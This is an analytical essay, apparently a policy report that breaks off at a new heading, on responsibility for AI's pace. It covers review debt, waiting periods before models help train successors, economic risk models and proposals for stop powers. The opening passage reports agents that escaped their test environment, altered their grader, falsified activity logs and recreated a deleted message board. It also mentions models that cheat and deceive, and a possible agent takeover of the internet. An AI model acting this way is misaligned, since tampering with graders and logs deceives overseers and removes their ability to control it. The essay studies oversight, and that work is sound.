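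The events at OpenAI support the argument from delegation better as a claim about who is responsible than as a description of how control is lost. The agents that reached Hugging Face's systems also altered the program that graded them and falsified their own activity logs. OpenAI then deleted their message board and rebuilt the service they had relied on, but within days of the evaluations restarting the agents had set up another board. Nobody had delegated any of that, so in the ordinary sense the agents did take some control. But OpenAI's staff had built the environment, set the permissions and restarted the evaluations, so they are still responsible, just as a dog's owner is responsible for a bite even if the dog slipped its lead.

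On 30 November, Altman and Brockman wrote that OpenAI would rather never build superintelligence than lose control of it. As Tech Trenches points out, they gave no threshold or timeline. If people lose control through small delegations, nobody can tell from a promise this general which delegation would break it.

### When nobody can check in time

The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in 2004 that machines that learn create a "responsibility gap", because the people who make and run them can no longer predict what they will do. Research by AI could widen the gap. If Harrow's agents change 300 parts of a training system every night and its reviewers can read only 20 of those changes a day, the head of research neither knows about nor controls the other 280. Blame usually requires knowledge and control, so she seems to be excused.

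A common reply is that people can be blamed for an earlier choice. A drunk driver who cannot control his car when he hits someone is still to blame because he could have chosen not to drink before driving. The head of research likewise chose to use changes that nobody had read, and she could have asked for 20. This reasoning applies well to her, but less well to a junior reviewer whom she has told to approve everything by morning. It also fails if no reasonable person could have foreseen the kind of harm that followed, though after 2026 few people at a frontier developer could claim that they had no reason to expect agents to get out of their test environments.

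Rosenbacke and colleagues distinguish two reasons checking might fail. People may not understand what they have built, or they may build it faster than they can check it. The researchers regard the second as a choice, since a company can take more time. More time may not solve the first problem. The Council on Foreign Relations speculates that a system that keeps rewriting its own algorithms might become mathematically illegible to its operators. If that happened, people could not fully answer for any decision made after the one to start the process.

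### Time to build and time to check

Rosenbacke and colleagues propose that developers publish two figures for each new generation of frontier models. The time to build runs from the start of training until the model is ready for release. The time to check is how long an independent team with full access takes to finish a review it defined beforehand. The review covers what the model can now do, what people can no longer trust it with, and what remains unexplained. They call this the time to check rather than the time to understand because understanding may never be complete.

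Suppose a model takes two months to build and three to check. After a year Harrow has built six models, and a single review team has finished checking three. A second team would clear the backlog, but each review would still end a month after the next model was ready. Harrow could fix that only by checking faster or by waiting for each review to finish.

Rosenbacke and colleagues call unresolved findings that pass from one generation to the next "review debt". They don't claim that checking must take less time than building, or that any particular ratio is dangerous. A developer would publish its checking and building times together with a rule, set in advance, about which checks it must complete before taking the next step. A developer could do this alone, without revealing anything about its methods.

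Something like review debt already exists. In its Risk Report of February 2026, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research. On 8 May, METR (2026) concluded in a review that the report did not adequately support this claim. By then Anthropic had a more capable model, Mythos, which it had been holding back from release since February. OpenAI engineers noticed some of the agents' unauthorised traffic in May, but the company understood what it meant only after an audit in July.

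A developer could easily manipulate the figures by starting the building clock late, or by defining the review so narrowly that it ended early. Rosenbacke and colleagues therefore want an outside supervisor to keep both clocks and the raw logs, and to publish any change in how time is counted. The length of a review also doesn't determine its quality, so the figures would show only whether checking was falling behind.

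### What a waiting period would slow

Amodei's remedy is a waiting period before a new model may help to improve its successors. Anthropic's waiting period lasts 14 days from the end of training and applies to any model that advances the frontier. He wants the law to require 60 to 90 days, as one of five principles for legislation. Alignment, security and safety work is exempt, so staff can study the new model immediately and use it to look for weaknesses. He calls the 14-day period an experiment and may lengthen it. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports his reasoning that even a limited delay keeps a new model from starting immediately on the next generation.

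Research does not stop during the wait, because staff can go on using the previous model. If the new model would make research v times as fast as the old one does, a wait of w days costs

delay = w × (1 − 1 / v).

If v is 1.5, which is probably high for a single generation, the old model does in 14 days what the new one would have done in 9.3, so the company loses 4.7 days. The table shows the same calculation for cycles of different lengths. A cycle is the time a developer needs to produce the next model with the new one's help.

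| Cycle without a wait | 14-day wait | 60-day wait | 90-day wait |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 180 days | 185 days (3% longer) | 200 days (11%) | 210 days (17%) |
| 90 days | 95 days (5%) | 110 days (22%) | 120 days (33%) |
| 30 days | 35 days (16%) | 45 days (50%) | 45 days (50%) |

In the bottom row, the old model finishes the whole job in 45 days, before either of the longer waits ends, so the new model contributes nothing to its successor. Real delays would be smaller where a long training run takes up much of the cycle, because AI assistance does little to shorten the run.

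At today's speeds, Anthropic therefore loses about five days per model under its rule. A longer wait would affect it more than the 180-day row suggests. The Indian Express lists three unreleased Anthropic models that finished training in July, in August or September, and in September or October. A 60-day wait would have kept the first out of capability research until September, when the second had finished training or was close to it.

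The wait matters most if development cycles become very short. Each generation can help build the next only after its wait is over, so a 14-day rule allows at most 26 such steps a year, however fast the models work. A wait of 60 to 90 days allows four to six. Such a wait would hardly slow research that takes months, but it would limit how fast runaway progress could go.

The wait is also meant to give people time to check. OpenAI needed about two months to understand its agents' behaviour, so 14 days would have been much too short, while 60 to 90 days would have been about enough. But the wait ends on a set date, whether or not anyone has finished checking. Under the kind of rule Rosenbacke and colleagues want, it would end when the reviewers had completed the checks.

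### Who can see whether a company waits

Anthropic decides what counts as capability work and what counts as safety work, and the two overlap. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers, grew partly out of safety research, and OpenAI then used it to make ChatGPT useful enough to attract millions of customers. A team that taught a new model to follow instructions more reliably during the 14 days could honestly call its work either capability or safety. Anthropic also decides whether a model advances the frontier and when its training has ended.

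Outsiders cannot see whether the company keeps to the rule. Tech Trenches notes that Amodei suggested an evaluator could judge where the line falls between capability and safety work, but he did not say that anyone would check the 14 days or record which jobs used the new model. The blog compares the rule to the written instructions its author gives his coding agents. One agent ignored a prohibition in capital letters, and he trusts only limits that the software enforces.

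Anthropic could answer much of this objection. It has already set up restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models, so it could presumably block capability teams from using a new model and log every exception. McCandlish defended the heavy redactions in METR's report by arguing that the details would show rivals how to go faster. A log of which teams used a model on which days would reveal far less, and an embedded evaluator could compare it with the work those teams did.

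The exemption for safety work also carries a risk, because it lets staff use a new model on the systems that are supposed to contain it during the 14 days when nobody yet knows the model well. If the model had learned to tamper with its graders, as OpenAI's agents did, it could leave a weakness in those systems. But barring new models from safety work would slow that work, since Anthropic's models found many of the more than 18,000 security flaws that the company fixed this autumn. Anthropic could instead have a person or an older model check every change the new model makes to its containment systems, though with thousands of changes the reviewers would soon face the same shortage of time.

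## Why different deciders would choose different speeds and directions

A 14-day wait delays each Anthropic model by about five days. The company measures that delay in revenue and in its position against rivals, while a patient who needs a drug that the next model might help discover measures it in days of illness. Someone who never expects to use the model may be glad that people have more time to check it. Even if they all agreed about the risks, they could reasonably want different speeds, so the choice depends on who makes it and whose interests that person considers.

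### When a developer's sums differ from society's

Suppose a developer can release a model six months sooner by skipping some tests. Society gains from the earlier release if

B > p × L

where B is the benefit to everyone, p is the added probability of a disaster and L is the loss it would cause. The developer counts only the part of each that falls on itself, so it goes ahead if

b × B > c × p × L

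where b is its share of the benefit and c its share of the loss. It reliably chooses as society would only if b and c are equal.

Suppose a developer can release a model earlier by skipping safety tests. The earlier release is worth $80 billion to society, and the developer keeps 2 per cent of that, or $1.6 billion. Skipping the tests adds a one in a thousand chance of a catastrophe costing $100 trillion, somewhat less than a year of the world's output. The expected loss is $100 billion, so society would do better to wait. But shareholders cannot lose more than the company is worth. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* puts Anthropic's value at around $1.3 trillion, after it reached $2 trillion on its first day of trading. A developer worth $1.3 trillion would expect to lose $1.3 billion, which is less than the $1.6 billion it would gain,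 so it would release the model too soon.

Now suppose the danger is a 1 per cent added chance of a cyberattack costing $300 billion, and the courts would make the developer pay for all of it. Society's expected loss is $3 billion, far less than the $80 billion benefit. The developer faces the same expected loss but still gains only $1.6 billion, so it holds the model back and goes too slowly.

The same company is therefore reckless about disasters too large for it to pay for, and too cautious about damage it would have to pay for in full. Stronger liability can cause the excessive caution, and it only partly corrects the recklessness, because a company can't lose more than it is worth.

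In 2004 the American economist William Nordhaus estimated that innovators in American business kept about 2.2 per cent of the value their innovations created between 1948 and 2001. Competitors copied them and prices fell, so customers got most of the rest. His estimate is the strongest support for the view that private companies innovate too slowly. AI may well fit the pattern, since its prices have been falling fast.

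But Nordhaus measured the value of having an innovation at all, while a developer in a race is mostly deciding whether to release it a little sooner. Suppose two rivals will finish equally good models a month apart. If the leader skips a month of tests, the public gets an extra month of use, worth perhaps $2 billion, while the leader earns $3 billion in profit on contracts its rival would otherwise have won. The leader gains more than society does because most of its gain is the rival's loss, an effect economists call business stealing.

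In 2013 Nicholas Bloom, Mark Schankerman and John Van Reenen found that American companies' research spending returned at least twice as much to society as to the companies themselves, even after allowing for business taken from rivals. This supports Nordhaus on how much companies spend on research, but it is weaker evidence about release dates, where being first matters more.

### Growth against extinction

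Someone who counted every benefit and loss would still have to decide how much risk to accept for how much gain. In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), the Stanford economist Charles Jones asks how long a society should run an AI that makes the economy grow by 10 per cent a year but carries a constant yearly risk of killing everyone. He calls his risk figures "completely made up" and uses them to find out which assumptions matter.

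His rule is to keep going until

value of a year of life ÷ yearly consumption = growth rate ÷ yearly risk of extinction.

Jones values a year of life for an average American at about $250,000, or about 6 times yearly consumption of about $40,000. With 10 per cent growth and a 1 per cent risk, the ratio of growth to risk is 10, so continuing to develop AI is worthwhile until people are rich enough to value a year of life at ten times their consumption. At a 2 per cent risk the ratio is 5, which is less than 6, so society should not start at all.

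How soon the left side reaches 10 depends on people's risk aversion, which economists write as γ (gamma). It measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people consume more. If γ is 1, the left side grows only with the logarithm of consumption, so consumption must rise 55-fold. That would take 40 years and carry a 33 per cent chance of extinction. If γ is 2, the left side equals 7 times consumption minus 1, with consumption measured relative to today's American average. It reaches 10 when consumption has risen by 57 per cent, so society should stop after four and a half years, having run a 4 per cent risk of extinction.

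By the same formula, rich people would accept less risk than poor people. With γ at 2 and 10 per cent growth, someone with average American consumption would accept a yearly risk of up to 1.7 per cent. Someone with half that consumption would accept up to 4 per cent, and someone with twice as much only 0.8 per cent. Investors and chief executives are rich, so by this reasoning they should want to go more slowly than most people. Many don't, perhaps because they think the risk is small or expect a larger share of the gains.

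Jones's second model replaces the yearly risk of extinction with a one-time risk, and also lets AI improve medicine. Without AI, consumption grows by 2 per cent a year and 1 per cent of people die each year. The table gives the highest chance of extinction that society should accept.

| Risk aversion (γ) | 10% growth | 10% growth, death rate halved | Unlimited consumption | Unlimited consumption, death rate halved |
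| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| About 1 | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 27% |

If γ is 2 or more, there is a limit to how much a person can benefit from consumption, so even unlimited wealth hardly raises the acceptable risk. Longer lives raise the acceptable risk a great deal, because in this model a person loses the same thing by dying in an AI catastrophe as by dying of cancer.

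Many people would reject this equivalence, which treats a 10 per cent chance of extinction as no worse than the certain death of a tenth of the population, and Jones acknowledges that they would therefore want lower limits. A commenter in the forum discussion *Chad Jones paper modeling AI and x-risk vs. growth* objects that the paper overlooks the real arguments against extinction and so greatly overvalues options that risk it.

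Caring more about future people can raise or lower the acceptable extinction risk from AI. When Jones gives the future more weight, with γ at 2 and unlimited consumption, the acceptable risk falls from 7.1 to 3.1 per cent if AI does nothing for health. If AI halves the death rate, the acceptable risk rises from 30 to 91 per cent, because all the later generations would live longer too. But this compares using AI now with never having it. If people could get the same medicine from safer AI a few decades later, they would lose only those decades of longer life by waiting, whereas extinction would mean losing everything.

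### Learning before adopting

Jones assumes that society knows the risk. In *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2024), the MIT economists Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman assume instead that society learns it over time. They model many sectors that can each adopt a powerful new technology, and find that adoption should be gradual, usually slow at first and faster later.

Adopting a technology slowly can be worthwhile because each year of use without a disaster is evidence that it is safe. Suppose there is an even chance that a technology is dangerous, and that a dangerous technology would have a 20 per cent chance of causing a disaster each year. After five years without a disaster, the chance that it is dangerous has fallen from 50 to about 25 per cent, and the case for wider use is stronger. Society has more reason to wait for this information if it can't easily give the technology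 up after something goes wrong.

They also find that slower adoption may be better for a technology that improves faster, if the possible damage is large and grows in proportion to the technology's productivity. Companies that ignore some of the damage they cause don't adopt at the best pace. A single rule for all sectors helps, but usually not enough, since a mistake in a hospital or a power grid does more harm than one in a film studio. Quartz's *The economic case for slowing down AI* sums up the tentative conclusion as slower deployment, with a tax on machine learning and limits on its use in particular sectors.

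Gans (2024), an economist at the University of Toronto, questions how this learning works. He argues that if people discover a technology's harms mainly by using it, slow adoption delays the discovery, so faster adoption may be better, particularly when it can be reversed. His argument is most persuasive for harms that appear early and do limited damage, such as false legal citations, and much weaker for a disaster that would leave nobody able to learn from it.

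These models describe how widely people use a technology, not how capable the best AI systems are. A society could adopt today's AI systems slowly while its laboratories trained much better ones, or the reverse. Businesses and regulators in each sector have more say over adoption than AI developers do.

### Age, illness and people not yet born

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, asks when superintelligence would be best for the people alive today. Nick Bostrom, a Swedish philosopher, compares it to risky surgery for a condition that would otherwise be fatal. Illness, ageing and other causes kill about 170,000 people a day, and he assumes that a successful superintelligence would keep everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old, with a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. Someone with 40 years left would live longer on average by accepting the gamble if

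(1 − risk) × 1,400 > 40,

which holds for any risk of death below about 97 per cent. If superintelligence added only 20 years of life, the limit would be 33 per cent.

Most of that willingness comes from treating the choice as now or never. When safety research keeps lowering the risk, a person should wait another year if

fall in the AI risk during the year > chance of dying that year × chance that AI goes well.

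The table applies a slightly more exact version of this rule, taken from Bostrom's simplest timing model, to an AI risk that starts at 20 per cent and falls by a fifth each year. Both figures are invented. The last row assumes that superintelligence would remove the other causes of extinction, and counts only whether humanity survives.

| Whose survival counts | Yearly chance of death or extinction from other causes | Best delay | AI risk accepted |
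| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A person with 60 years left | 1.7% | 4.9 years | 7% |
| A person with 40 years left | 2.5% | 3.2 years | 10% |
| A person with 20 years left | 5% | Under 6 months | 18% |
| A person with 10 years left | 10% | None | 20% |
| Humanity as a whole | 0.1% | 17 years | 0.4% |

An older or sicker person should therefore want superintelligence sooner, and anyone who thinks only of their own survival should accept far more risk than humanity should. The forum essay *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* reaches the same conclusion and warns that this means a selfish developer who learned to make AI safer might respond by launching earlier.

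People don't value all years equally. If they care less about the distant future, they give less weight to the centuries they might gain, so waiting looks better, unless life afterwards would be so much better that they are impatient to reach it. People also tend to value each extra year less the more years they have. Few would toss a coin that either doubled their remaining life or killed them at once, and Bostrom finds that this caution somewhat lengthens the best delay.

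Bostrom also considers giving extra weight to the worst off. Poor and sick people have less to lose and less time to wait, so this weighting favours an earlier launch. If one thinks instead that about 70 years is a full life and further years add little, young people have the stronger claim and the best launch date is much later. Bostrom rejects that view, partly because old age is unpleasant mainly due to illness, which superintelligence might cure.

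Bostrom expects safety research to go fastest once researchers can study the finished system. Under many assumptions, he concludes, the best plan is to develop the capability quickly and then delay full deployment for some months or a few years. Anthropic did nearly the reverse in November, when it delayed pretraining and kept selling its existing models. Bostrom treats the period before the capability exists as harder to influence, and he does not claim to have settled policy. He warns that a badly designed pause might push the work into military programmes, or let chips and methods improve until there is a sudden jump in capability.

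These results change if future people count. Bostrom calculated in his 2003 essay "Astronomical Waste" that, on a utilitarian view, cutting the risk of extinction by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than ten million years. This is compatible with the newer paper, which deliberately leaves out people who do not yet exist. *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating*, a forum essay, opposes the 2003 essay's reasoning and treats it as the intellectual basis of the case for slowing AI down.

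Critics question whether such a narrow view should guide anyone, because people also want their children to live well and the world to continue, and a count of their own life-years leaves this out. In the discussion under the forum version, *Optimal timing for superintelligence*, Bostrom agreed that people have such preferences and described his view as possibly one element in a more complex ethics. The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström calls the paper's position abhorrent in present circumstances. He wrote, at 58, that his own chance of reaching 65 depended on the race to superintelligence (Häggström, in *Full speed ahead*).

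Real deciders have a mix of these interests. American voters are richer than most of the world's people, which should make them more cautious, but also older, which should make them less so. Laboratory staff are mostly young, but many own shares that gain value as AI advances. An official who wanted to represent everybody would have to decide how much weight to give to a dying patient, a healthy child and someone born in 2100, and could not work that out from any estimate of AI risk.

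### How profits steer what people invent

Slowing down would not by itself change what developers build. Economists call the idea that inventors work on whatever pays "directed technical change". In the modern theory, which Daron Acemoglu set out from 1998 onwards, inventors earn more from products that save on something expensive or that many people will buy. In 2004 he and Joshua Linn found that drug companies brought out more new medicines for age groups that were growing. Researchers also tend to build on whichever technology is already ahead, so an early lead can last long after the reason for it has gone.

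AI developers have good reason to concentrate on programming because companies pay well for it, computers can check the answers, and it speeds up the developers' own research. Customers will also pay for some kinds of safety. A bank wants a model that doesn't invent figures or leak its clients' records, but it has much less reason to pay for one that refuses to help a stranger attack a water plant, because the attack would harm somebody else. In the Harrow case, the head of research gave the safeguards team whatever compute was left.

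Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo apply the theory to jobs. Some technology takes over tasks that people used to do, while some creates new tasks for them or makes them better at the old ones. In a 2019 study, they estimated that the two effects on American labour demand roughly balanced in the four decades after 1947, but that from 1987 to 2017 technology displaced work about twice as fast as it created new work. They fear that AI will continue this trend, and that some automation saves so little that hardly anyone gains from it.

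Taxes are one reason an employer might automate a job when the country would be better off if a person did it. Daron Acemoglu, Andrea Manera and Pascual Restrepo estimated that American taxes on labour were more than 25 per cent, while taxes on equipment and software had fallen to about 5 per cent. Suppose a worker costs her employer $100,000 a year, including $25,000 of tax, and software that does the same job costs $90,000, including $4,000 of tax. The employer saves $10,000 by replacing her. Without the taxes, her work costs $75,000 and the software costs $86,000. If her take-home pay is a fair measure of what her time is worth, replacing her uses $11,000 more of the country's resources for the same result. In July 2025, Congress widened the tax gap by letting companies deduct the full cost of new equipment immediately.

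AI can also help workers. Erik Brynjolfsson and colleagues studied about 5,000 customer-support staff whose employer gave them an AI assistant. Staff resolved about 14 per cent more problems an hour, and novices about a third more. An employer could use the same technology to cut staff, so the direction AI takes depends only partly on which products developers choose to build. People who want AI to help workers may therefore need to ask as much of employers and tax authorities as of laboratories.

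### Building the protection first

In 2002, Bostrom proposed another approach to direction, called differential technological development. It aims to hold back dangerous technologies and speed up protective ones, so that the protective ones arrive first. Even someone who thinks an invention is inevitable can accept this aim. In 2022, Jonas Sandbrink and colleagues extended the idea to safer technologies that can substitute for risky ones.

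Suppose a model that can find software flaws arrives in January, and a way to repair them automatically arrives in July. For six months, attackers can exploit flaws faster than companies can repair them. If developers instead give the model to defenders in January and to everyone else in July, total progress is the same and the danger is much smaller. Anthropic did something like this when it used its models to find flaws in its own systems.

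*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) makes a similar case for protecting human judgement. It predicts that AI will speed up mathematics and computing far more than work that needs slow experiments, and will barely speed up human thinking. If history had run ten times as fast, the Cuban Missile Crisis would have lasted 31 hours, and Kennedy would have had 20 minutes to answer Khrushchev's ultimatum. The essay therefore recommends building AI tools for forecasting, negotiation and advice to governments before they are urgently needed.

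Protective technology is often unprofitable. A vaccine against a disease that nobody has yet released has no customers, and a better method of checking AI systems helps rivals as much as its inventor. Charities and governments have more reason than companies to pay for such work, though an army may also want the dangerous technology.

### How developers split their effort

The best public figure for the share of research compute a frontier developer gives to safety is still Anthropic's 6 per cent, from its sample week. In 2023 OpenAI promised to devote a fifth of the compute it had then secured, over four years, to controlling superintelligence. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite reports that it broke this promise. The Emerging Technology Observatory, a project at Georgetown University, estimated in 2024 that about 2 per cent of all AI research articles concerned safety.

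Anthropic has been moving staff more quickly than the compute figures suggest. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company had already transferred dozens of technical employees, mostly from reinforcement learning, pretraining and the teams that run its models for customers. It then began moving more than 100 others, including some of its senior technical leaders, to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards. These people could otherwise have been making the next model more capable, so the transfers are a real sacrifice for the company.

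None of these percentages shows what the right split would be. The companies draw the line between safety and capability themselves, some safety work needs people more than chips, and article counts measure effort poorly. The timing model gives a reason to think the split may matter more than the speed. For a person with 40 years left, the best plan was to wait 3.2 years and accept a 10 per cent risk. If more safety research made the risk fall by two fifths a year instead of one fifth, the best plan would be to wait 2.9 years and accept a 4.5 per cent risk. That would benefit both people who want AI sooner and people who want it safer. How much extra research would double the rate is unknown, and the gain would shrink as researchers solved the easier problems.

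### Whether anyone can choose a good direction

The main reply to these arguments is that nobody can tell in advance which direction is good. Governments have chosen badly. In 1982 Japan began a ten-year, state-funded programme to build "fifth generation" computers that would reason by formal logic, but it led to few commercial products. Companies have not predicted much better. In 2017 Google researchers published the transformer, the network design behind today's chatbots, as a method for translation, and OpenAI used it to build the GPT models that became Google's main competition.

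Effects on jobs are just as hard to predict. The total number of bank tellers in America did not fall between 1988 and 2004, although cash machines had seemed a clear threat to their jobs. The average urban branch went from about 20 tellers to 13, but branches became cheaper to run, so banks opened many more of them. Safety research can have unexpected results too. An official who tried to favour it in 2017 might well have funded the human-feedback training that later made chatbots commercially successful.

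These cases are good evidence against detailed planning, but developers and tax authorities influence AI's direction whether or not they can foresee the results. Leaving that direction to profit is also a choice, and in some matters the bias is predictable, since companies will underpay for protection that mainly benefits strangers.

A government can also pay for a goal without knowing how anyone will reach it. In 2020 the United States ordered Covid vaccines in advance from six developers using three techniques. Some were late or failed, but the country needed only a few to succeed. The same approach could work for a test that detects whether a model is deceiving its evaluators, if somebody could define success in advance, which is harder than for a vaccine.

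In *Regulating the Direction of Innovation*, Gans (2024) models two competing lines of research whose harms nobody knows beforehand. Without regulation, the market puts too much effort into the line that is ahead. He finds that making companies pay for harm afterwards usually works better than restricting research in advance, because by then everyone knows which line was harmful. This is a strong argument for most harms, but it fails when the damage exceeds what the company is worth. A developer worth $1.3 trillion could not pay for the $100 trillion catastrophe, and the courts might not survive to order payment.

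## From who is responsible to who gets the power to stop

If no court can make a developer pay for the largest disasters, someone must be able to stop a training run or a release before the harm happens. People usually want to use that power on whoever they hold responsible for the pace of AI. If they are wrong about who that is, using it may have little effect.

### What each answer leads to

Those who hold developers responsible tend to favour safety cases and liability. A safety case requires the developer to show that a training run is safe enough, so officials no longer have to show that it is dangerous. Liability makes the developer pay if it was wrong. Under negligence, the usual American rule for accidents, victims must prove that the company failed to take reasonable care. Under strict liability, which courts apply to blasting and some defective products, the company pays no matter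 how careful it was. In passages that Mowshowitz quotes, Amodei accepts the negligence rule, wants several parties to share the cost according to fault, and says that obeying an AI law should not protect a developer from lawsuits.

Both instruments fail if the developer has less choice than it seems to have. If foreign competition sets most of the pace, a careful American company would pay for its safety cases and lose customers to a rival that writes none, while the frontier would advance about as fast as before.

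Blaming funders leads to disclosure, such as the warnings in Anthropic's prospectus, and to conditions on funding. A lender could pay each instalment of a data-centre loan only after an outside evaluator had reported on the latest model. Rosenbacke and colleagues want investment funds to put the same questions to every developer they own and to publish which ones have answered. A trustee who ignored a risk that others had named publicly could not later claim that nobody knew about it. In the Harrow case, such a rule would have made the fund ask about the tests before it set a June deadline. It would not have affected a rival that paid for training from its own profits, as Google largely can.

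If governments are mainly responsible, the natural tools are licences and treaties. Developers would need a licence to start a training run or release a model, and treaties would bind developers in other countries. Licensing fails if the skills and chips needed are more widespread than lawmakers think, because the work moves to countries that require no licence. It also fails if the government itself wants to move fast. An administration that wants its country to win could approve its favoured developers quickly and refuse licences to punish the others.

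Votes and citizens' assemblies can settle how much risk a country accepts, so they suit people who think the public should be responsible for that choice. But if a few companies actually set the pace, a vote might mainly protect them from blame, since they could respond to every later complaint by pointing to the result.

### Amodei's two plans

In his September essay, Amodei explained why he had changed his mind about slowing down. He thought a pause made little sense in 2023 because researchers couldn't learn much about the dangers from such weak models. He compared studying them to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models cheat, deceive and break into computers, so researchers can study these faults directly. He thinks an extra year or two of this work could greatly reduce the risk. He also feared that a swarm of agents like OpenAI's could take over much of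 the internet within six to twelve months, though this was a personal forecast.

His plan had three steps. Each frontier company would admit embedded evaluators, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and democratic governments would seek an understanding with authoritarian ones. The first step was the only one a company could take without anyone else's consent, and Anthropic committed to it at once. Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that neither Altman nor Musk endorsed the whole plan, although both backed pacing. The September plan did not specify who could stop a company that broke its promises.

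The five legislative principles of 30 November do outline this. The fullest account is Mynavi News' Japanese-language *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026). Developers at or near the frontier would have to disclose serious incidents and assess a new model's risks when they start training it, when they start using it internally, and before they release it. Government bodies or approved outsiders would test the models. If a model posed an unacceptable risk to society, an authority could block its training, internal use or release through a clear procedure. The law would require embedded evaluators and the waiting period, which the responsible agency could extend. Safeguards would have to keep up with capability, and the authority could halt training or deployment if they did not. States could pass stricter laws in most areas.

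In June, Anthropic proposed a narrower version. According to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, it would have let an agency block or withdraw models, much as the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies aircraft before they fly. The rules would have covered developers that train with more than 10^25 operations and either earn over $500 million from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. The November version goes further because it extends to the decision to start training, before there is a finished model to inspect.

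### OpenAI's two principles

On the same day, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and Brockman proposed limits on how capable superintelligence may become relative to people, which would loosen as safety methods improve. They also proposed that developers show they have sufficient safeguards before passing each capability threshold. To measure capability they favour perplexity, alongside other tests. Perplexity scores how well a model predicts text:

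perplexity = e^(−average of ln p)

where p is the probability the model gave to each word that actually came next. A model that always gives the right word a probability of 1/8 has a perplexity of 8, and a better model has a lower score.

Perplexity takes little computation to measure and, unlike an exam score, has no ceiling of 100 per cent. But developers could compare scores only if they used the same text, divided it into the same units, and had trained no model on it. A larger problem is that reinforcement learning can make a model much better at programming or hacking while hardly improving its prediction of ordinary text, so a limit on perplexity alone would miss much of the progress since 2024. It is also hard to place people on the scale. In 1951 the American mathematician Claude Shannon had people guess the next letter in English text, and could estimate only that the uncertainty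 was between 0.6 and 1.3 bits per letter.

OpenAI would base the first threshold on whether people can still monitor what a model does. Constantin (2026) notes in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that OpenAI's post doesn't specify the first limit, who would check compliance or what would follow a breach. Altman called the proposal a "high-level idea" and said the details would matter a lot, according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question*.

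### Limits on compute

Anthropic's threshold of 10^25 operations would determine which companies the rules cover, while a compute cap would ban training runs above a set size. In November 2025, researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian nonprofit that expects superintelligence to be catastrophic, drafted an agreement for the United States and China to lead. It would ban training runs above 10^24 operations, about a twentieth of what Epoch AI estimates was used to train GPT-4.

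A cap also has to fall over time. If it stayed at the size of today's largest run, better methods alone would still raise the frontier at roughly

ln(3) / ln(15) = 0.41

of its present speed, or nearly 6 points a year instead of 14, and somewhat less if the cap also slowed research on methods.

| Proposal | Trigger | Who decides | Who enforces | What they check |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Amodei's three steps, September 2026 | None; evaluators work continuously | Companies, then governments | The company's own promise at step one; governments later | Whether companies follow their stated safety practices |
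| Amodei's five principles, November 2026 | Start of training, internal use or release; a new level of capability | A public authority | The same authority, with courts awarding damages | Risks, safeguards, incidents and the waiting period |
| OpenAI's two principles, November 2026 | A capability threshold, without a number | Nobody named, though "society" should settle the ultimate limit | Nobody named | At first, whether people can monitor the model |
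| Compute cap, as drafted in 2025 | A run above 10^24 operations | Governments that sign | Those governments, with international inspectors | Chips and what runs on them |

### "Who Can Say No?"

Rosenbacke and colleagues wrote their October paper because they thought the debate had too many detailed plans and no first step. They define control as the effective capacity of identifiable people and institutions to notice a serious problem, challenge the decision and prevent or interrupt the action while that can still change the outcome. Those people and institutions must also answer for failing to use this capacity. By this definition, someone who can only warn, audit or publish has no control.

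They put three questions to every developer, funder, regulator and large user of AI. Who inside the organisation can say no, and who answers for saying yes? Who outside checks the decision, and what can they do if they disagree? What happens when AI builds AI faster than anyone can check it? An adequate answer needs a named person, a date, a number that someone else can measure, and a stop that somebody has used or tested under independent observation. An organisation may instead admit that it has never used or tested one. They would rather read "we have not yet stopped anything" than a description of a process. They also think the number of decisions changed after a challenge is more informative than the number of stops, since frequent stops may mean either vigilance or poor earlier work.

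The first proposed stage is publication, which a developer can do alone without slowing down. The second is a contract that gives an outsider the power to stop a short list of actions, such as starting a run above a certain size or letting agents work outside a sandbox. The contract would take effect only once enough developers had signed, so no company would have to bind itself first. A law would follow, because a company facing a costly stop could withdraw from a contract.

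They support this order with fifty older mechanisms, from the football referee to the emergency brake on trains, and say that nearly all of them began as a single rule. But they chose the fifty to illustrate a point, so the list would leave out rules that began small and led nowhere. They acknowledge that the list is not evidence that any mechanism would work for AI. They also disclose that three of them work on tools for reviewing decisions.

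Anthropic has published more about its arrangements than most developers. The table applies the test to them.

| Question | Named person | Date | Number | Stop used or tested |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who inside can say no? | Amodei and McCandlish, who must agree | Current policy in force since July 2026 | No public count of decisions that staff challenged or changed | Management delayed its own run; no known test by outsiders |
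| Who outside checks? | METR, but no person with power to stop | October 2026 | Six staff | None |
| What if AI outpaces checking? | Nobody named for the 14-day rule | November 2026 | 14 days, but no published time to check | No known test |

Anthropic passes the test on dates and partly passes on names. It does badly on numbers, because its headcount and waiting time measure how much checking it allows but not whether checking has ever changed a decision. No row contains an independently observed stop. McCandlish can in principle refuse a plan that Amodei wants, but he is not known to have done so. The Long-Term Benefit Trust could replace most of the board, but that would be too slow to stop a particular training run. Anthropic could improve its answers now by publishing how many plans its staff challenged last year and how many of those it changed.

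OpenAI would do better on one point, because its nonprofit's safety committee has explicit authority to halt releases. That authority also makes the committee responsible when it doesn't use it. Not For Private Gain (2026), a group that campaigns over OpenAI's restructuring, argues that because of this authority, the nonprofit must answer for how the company handled the attack on Hugging Face.

### Embedded evaluators as they now work

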